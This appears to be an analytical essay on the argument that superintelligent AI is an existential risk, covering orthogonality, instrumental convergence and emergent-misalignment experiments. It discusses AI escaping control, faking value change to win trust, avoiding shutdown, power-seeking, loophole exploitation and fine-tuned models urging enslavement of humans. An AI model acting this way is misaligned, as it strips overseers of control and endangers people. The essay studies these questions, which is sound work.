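Becoming more trustworthy doesn't always benefit an AI. Suppose an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, but will only raid the surrounding fields if it can't tell which it is. An AI that can't lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever this is true, so its silence reveals a weak one. If destruction of the castle is a loss of 100 and a raid is a loss of 10, the honest AI has an expected loss of 0.5 × 100 = 50, while one that everybody knows to be a liar loses only 10.

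The benefits may not last, either. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance and agree to care equally about both products. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its values. By their shared standard, the extra thumbtacks would more than make up for having no paperclips, so they agree. The original paperclip maximizer now hates paperclips, although it accepted each change because the change was an improvement by its standard at the time. It could have protected itself by refusing any change that was bad by its original standard, but its allies would then have had less reason to trust it.

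So the ability to change goals can help or hinder an agent. It could also make an AI safer. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström imagine a paperclip maximizer that is still weak enough for its programmers to switch off. To win their trust, it starts to care about what they want, and later about humanity as a whole. As a result, it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips when it becomes powerful enough to do so.

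But this only works while the AI needs people's trust and can't fake the change. They expect that an AI that quickly became the most powerful agent would keep its goal, because it wouldn't have to worry about how anyone treated it. People who worry about existential risk fear this kind of AI most.

### The argument rebuilt

Müller and Cannon thought that treating instrumental intelligence as one part of general intelligence didn't help the standard argument, because a superintelligence would need all of general intelligence.

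But a machine with all of it has the instrumental part too, and that is the part that would let it build factories and outwit people. A burglar who also plays the piano has everything he needs to break into houses. His other skills make the neighborhood safer only if they somehow keep him from burgling. A defender of the standard argument can therefore use "intelligence" in the general sense throughout, and say something about the other skills:

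- **Control.** An AI with superhuman general intelligence is a realistic prospect, and it *could* escape human control.
- **Means.** General intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so this AI would be extremely good at achieving its final goal, whatever that was.
- **Danger.** There is a real chance that it would start with a goal that it could best achieve by killing or permanently disempowering humanity.
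- **Reflection.** Its other skills, including the ability to reflect on its goal, would not reliably make that goal safe before it was too late.
- **Conclusion.** Superintelligent AI is therefore an existential risk.

This version doesn't depend on an ambiguity, and it allows the AI to do any amount of thinking about ethics. It is also compatible with goal-free skills, which, if they exist, are among the "other skills" in the Reflection premise.

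The word "could" in the Control premise comes from a LessWrong comment on *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* The commenter pointed out that few people who worry about AI think it would *definitely* escape human control, while most think it could, and some think the chance is unacceptably high. This objection led VCM to concede that the singularity claim might not need to be so strong.

The commenter was right, because risk is a matter of probability. Suppose, for illustration, that people have a 20 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence, that it has a 30 percent chance of starting with a dangerous goal, and that reflection has a 50 percent chance of failing to correct that goal in time. The overall risk is then 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 3 percent, and few people would board a plane with that chance of crashing.

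Other skeptics can still reject the Control premise. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) assesses three objections common in the media, one of which appeals to "checkpoints for intervention", roughly the opportunities people would have to step in. That objection does not depend on what intelligence is.

Müller and Cannon would reject the Reflection premise, since VCM doubted that a system general enough to escape human control could also have *any* goal. The rebuilt argument makes a much weaker assumption, that the AI has one dangerous goal and keeps it long enough to do the damage.

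To show that the Reflection premise is false, Müller and Cannon would have to argue that reflection reliably leads to goals compatible with human survival. They don't, but they could instead say that nobody has given good enough reasons to believe the premise. This would fit their stated aim better, since VCM asked for an argument with "decent inductive support for the premises", not a proof.

### Does reflection make goals safe?

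The only evidence so far about how general intelligence and reflection combine comes from people, and it isn't very encouraging. One LessWrong commenter noted that people have pursued extremely different goals for years, citing Hitler, a Buddhist seeking nirvana, and Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Another returned to Müller and Cannon's example of an adult who lets a child win at chess so that they both have fun. A different adult might also look beyond the game but decide that the child needs to learn that the world is a hard place, and so play to win.

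The same commenter said that if reflection reliably corrected bad goals, a country fighting a war of aggression would notice its mistake and stop. A third commenter suggested that a clever agent could reflect like a lawyer, looking for the best case for what it already believes. More intelligence would then make its mistakes harder to correct. These are only examples, and people may be worse at reflecting than a superintelligence would be. But Müller and Cannon also use human reflection as evidence, so they can't easily dismiss its failures.

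If the orthogonality thesis is right, the moving goals that Stuart Armstrong described stay similar to what they were at the start and can settle in many different places, whereas if Häggström's Moral Realism Tall Order is right, they all converge on the same final goal wherever they start.

There could also be a few lakes. A commenter imagined an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who each become more intelligent. Each might go on preferring their own country, because the preference comes from their history and not from a mistake in reasoning. Other positions might not last. Someone who claims to care equally about all creatures but eats meat might eventually have to give up one or the other. According to Häggström, AI safety researchers would then mainly need to work out which lakes are good for people and make sure that an AI starts with a goal that leads to one of them.

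The Reflection premise can be true even if reflection changes goals a great deal and in a predictable direction. It is false only if reflection would turn nearly every goal that developers might give an AI into a safe one, and soon enough.

An AI that followed the moral truth might still destroy humanity. Bostrom considered what would happen if that truth were hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible. An AI that acted on it would want to turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are surely not the best arrangement for this, so the AI would replace us. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which humanity keeps the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe is used to produce pleasure. But Häggström notes that if the Tall Order were also true, the AI would follow the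 moral truth and we might not be able to impose a compromise.

Häggström can't rule out the Tall Order, so he treats it as a matter of probability. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if the Tall Order is false and zero if it is true. Someone who gives the Tall Order a one in four chance of being true should then put the risk at 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 0 = 7.5 percent, so the possibility of moral realism lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

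That is correct, but it doesn't establish much, because almost any uncertainty leaves some risk. Häggström is aware of this and says that by "nonzero" he doesn't mean "very small". He estimates the risk over the next hundred years at around 10 percent, but he bases that estimate on a book-length argument about AI, not on this one.

### Do intelligence and values come together in practice?

Some writers think the standard argument wrongly treats an AI's intelligence and its values as separate. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen argues that language models learn both at once. They learn from human writing which words are likely to come next, and people mostly write things that their readers will find true and acceptable. If someone asks a language model to design a paperclip factory, it may suggest new materials, but Heylighen thinks there is no chance that it will suggest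 using human flesh.

He also thinks that an AI *needs* values like ours to be intelligent. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000<sup>500</sup>, or 10<sup>2000</sup>, possible 500-word answers. No computer could check them all against a utility function. Language models avoid this by considering only plausible continuations, and human values are part of what determines which continuations are plausible. An AI that ignored everything except paperclips would have to work out every obstacle it might face, from termites to meteorites, and would never finish.

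This is a good reason to doubt that a real AI would calculate the best action from scratch, but not to think that it needs human values. AlphaZero can't check every game of chess either, and it learned which moves to consider by playing to win. An AI could likewise learn which plans are worth considering from what has worked before, without learning to avoid the cruel ones. Heylighen's claim about the factory is also too strong. A language model is trained on many horror stories, and could presumably make the suggestion if asked to write one.

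*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a LessWrong post, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. Its author accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible, but doubts that one would emerge from realistic training and competition. The machine would have to keep its concept of a paperclip while its understanding of physics changed completely, and keep caring about paperclips after realizing that this goal was an accident of training. The author expects it to lose to AIs that value intelligence and power for their own sake, since they wouldn't have to preserve such a goal.

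A commenter objected that ants are very successful without being clever, and the author admits that an AI with a stupid goal might defeat its rivals before competition could weed it out. But even if the post is right, it doesn't help Müller and Cannon, because the author says the winner could be "utterly indifferent to whether we survive". An AI that reflected on paperclips and decided to pursue intelligence instead could still want the atoms we are made of, so this kind of entanglement makes the Reflection premise more plausible.

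### When narrow training changes a model's values

Experiments on emergent misalignment test more directly how values and abilities are connected. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user hadn't been told about. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, some of which said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect didn't appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

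The code was nearly the same in both cases, so the model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly write bad code. This supports Heylighen's view that a model's values are tied to what it has learned about people, and to each other. Developers may not be able to change one value without changing others.

But the model kept making sense when its values got worse. The misaligned answers that Betley and colleagues counted were all coherent. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues then produced a clearer version of the effect by training smaller models on, among other things, bad medical advice. Up to 40 percent of the answers were misaligned, while about 99 percent were coherent. Coherent answers don't require much skill, so these figures don't rule out some loss of skill on harder tasks. Still, if a model needed good values to think, we would expect its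 answers to become less coherent as its values got worse.

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) raises the possibility that whatever makes a language model good at analyzing data also makes it easier to sway with things that aren't evidence. If so, choosing the most capable model could even mean choosing a less reliable one.

### How likely is a dangerous goal?

Müller and Cannon's objection leaves the Danger premise alone, but other philosophers think this is where the argument is weakest. Part of the trouble is that the orthogonality thesis says only what is possible. The author of *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that people confuse three claims:

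- A highly intelligent AI with a harmful goal is possible.
- There is a substantial chance that a highly intelligent AI would have a harmful goal.
- An AI's intelligence tells us nothing about its goals, so a harmful one is almost certain.

Bostrom's arguments support the claim that an AI could have terrible goals, but the Danger premise requires a substantial chance that it would. Developers don't pick goals at random, and hardly any of them want to wipe out humanity, so the author thinks safe goals could be common even if terrible ones are possible.

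The usual way to fill this gap is the instrumental convergence thesis, that nearly every goal gives an AI a reason to seek power. If so, the goal doesn't have to be harmful in itself. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that this conflates several claims. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for existential risk requires that an AI want power so much that it would permanently disempower humanity to get it, which is a stronger claim than that power is useful to the AI or that it will seek some.

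Thorstad also examines a mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues that most goals favor avoiding shutdown. In a simplified version, an AI can be switched off, go into the left room or go into the right room, and it values these outcomes at 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Being switched off comes first in only two of the six possible orders, so in the other four the AI would rather stay on.

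Thorstad objects that counting preference orders doesn't tell us how likely each one is. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he doesn't think he could easily have turned out the other way, even though swapping the two values on paper is easy. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options produces many more orders in which he prefers a crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. If we replaced the "off" state with a large enough network of harmless states that the AI could never leave, we would conclude by the same method that most AIs would choose to go there.

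This is a strong objection to getting probabilities by counting goals. Thorstad's evidence that real AI would be safe is weaker. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But Müller and Cannon's critics would expect roughly this, since an AI can answer ethics questions correctly without being motivated by the answers. The models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested sometimes exploited loopholes even after being told not to.

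A broader complaint is that nobody has good evidence for any of these probabilities. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of when disaster might occur. They also found that few papers considered the companies, infrastructure and politics on which any future AI would depend. This is a reason to distrust precise estimates, including very low ones as well as high ones.

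In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. He asks what an agent would do if we knew nothing about its final goals except that it pursued them rationally. In many situations, we couldn't predict its choice, because we can't say which option gives it more power without knowing what it wants. An army, for example, is more useful than a laboratory for some goals and less useful for others.

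The prediction is much easier if one option offers almost unlimited power. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and an agent can either accept one of them now or gain the power to choose freely among all three. Choosing freely can't be worse, whatever the agent wants, and if we know nothing about its preferences, there is a two in three chance that it will be better. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. The Control premise describes such agents, so his result helps the argument most in the case it was meant for, provided that an AI ever gets such a chance.
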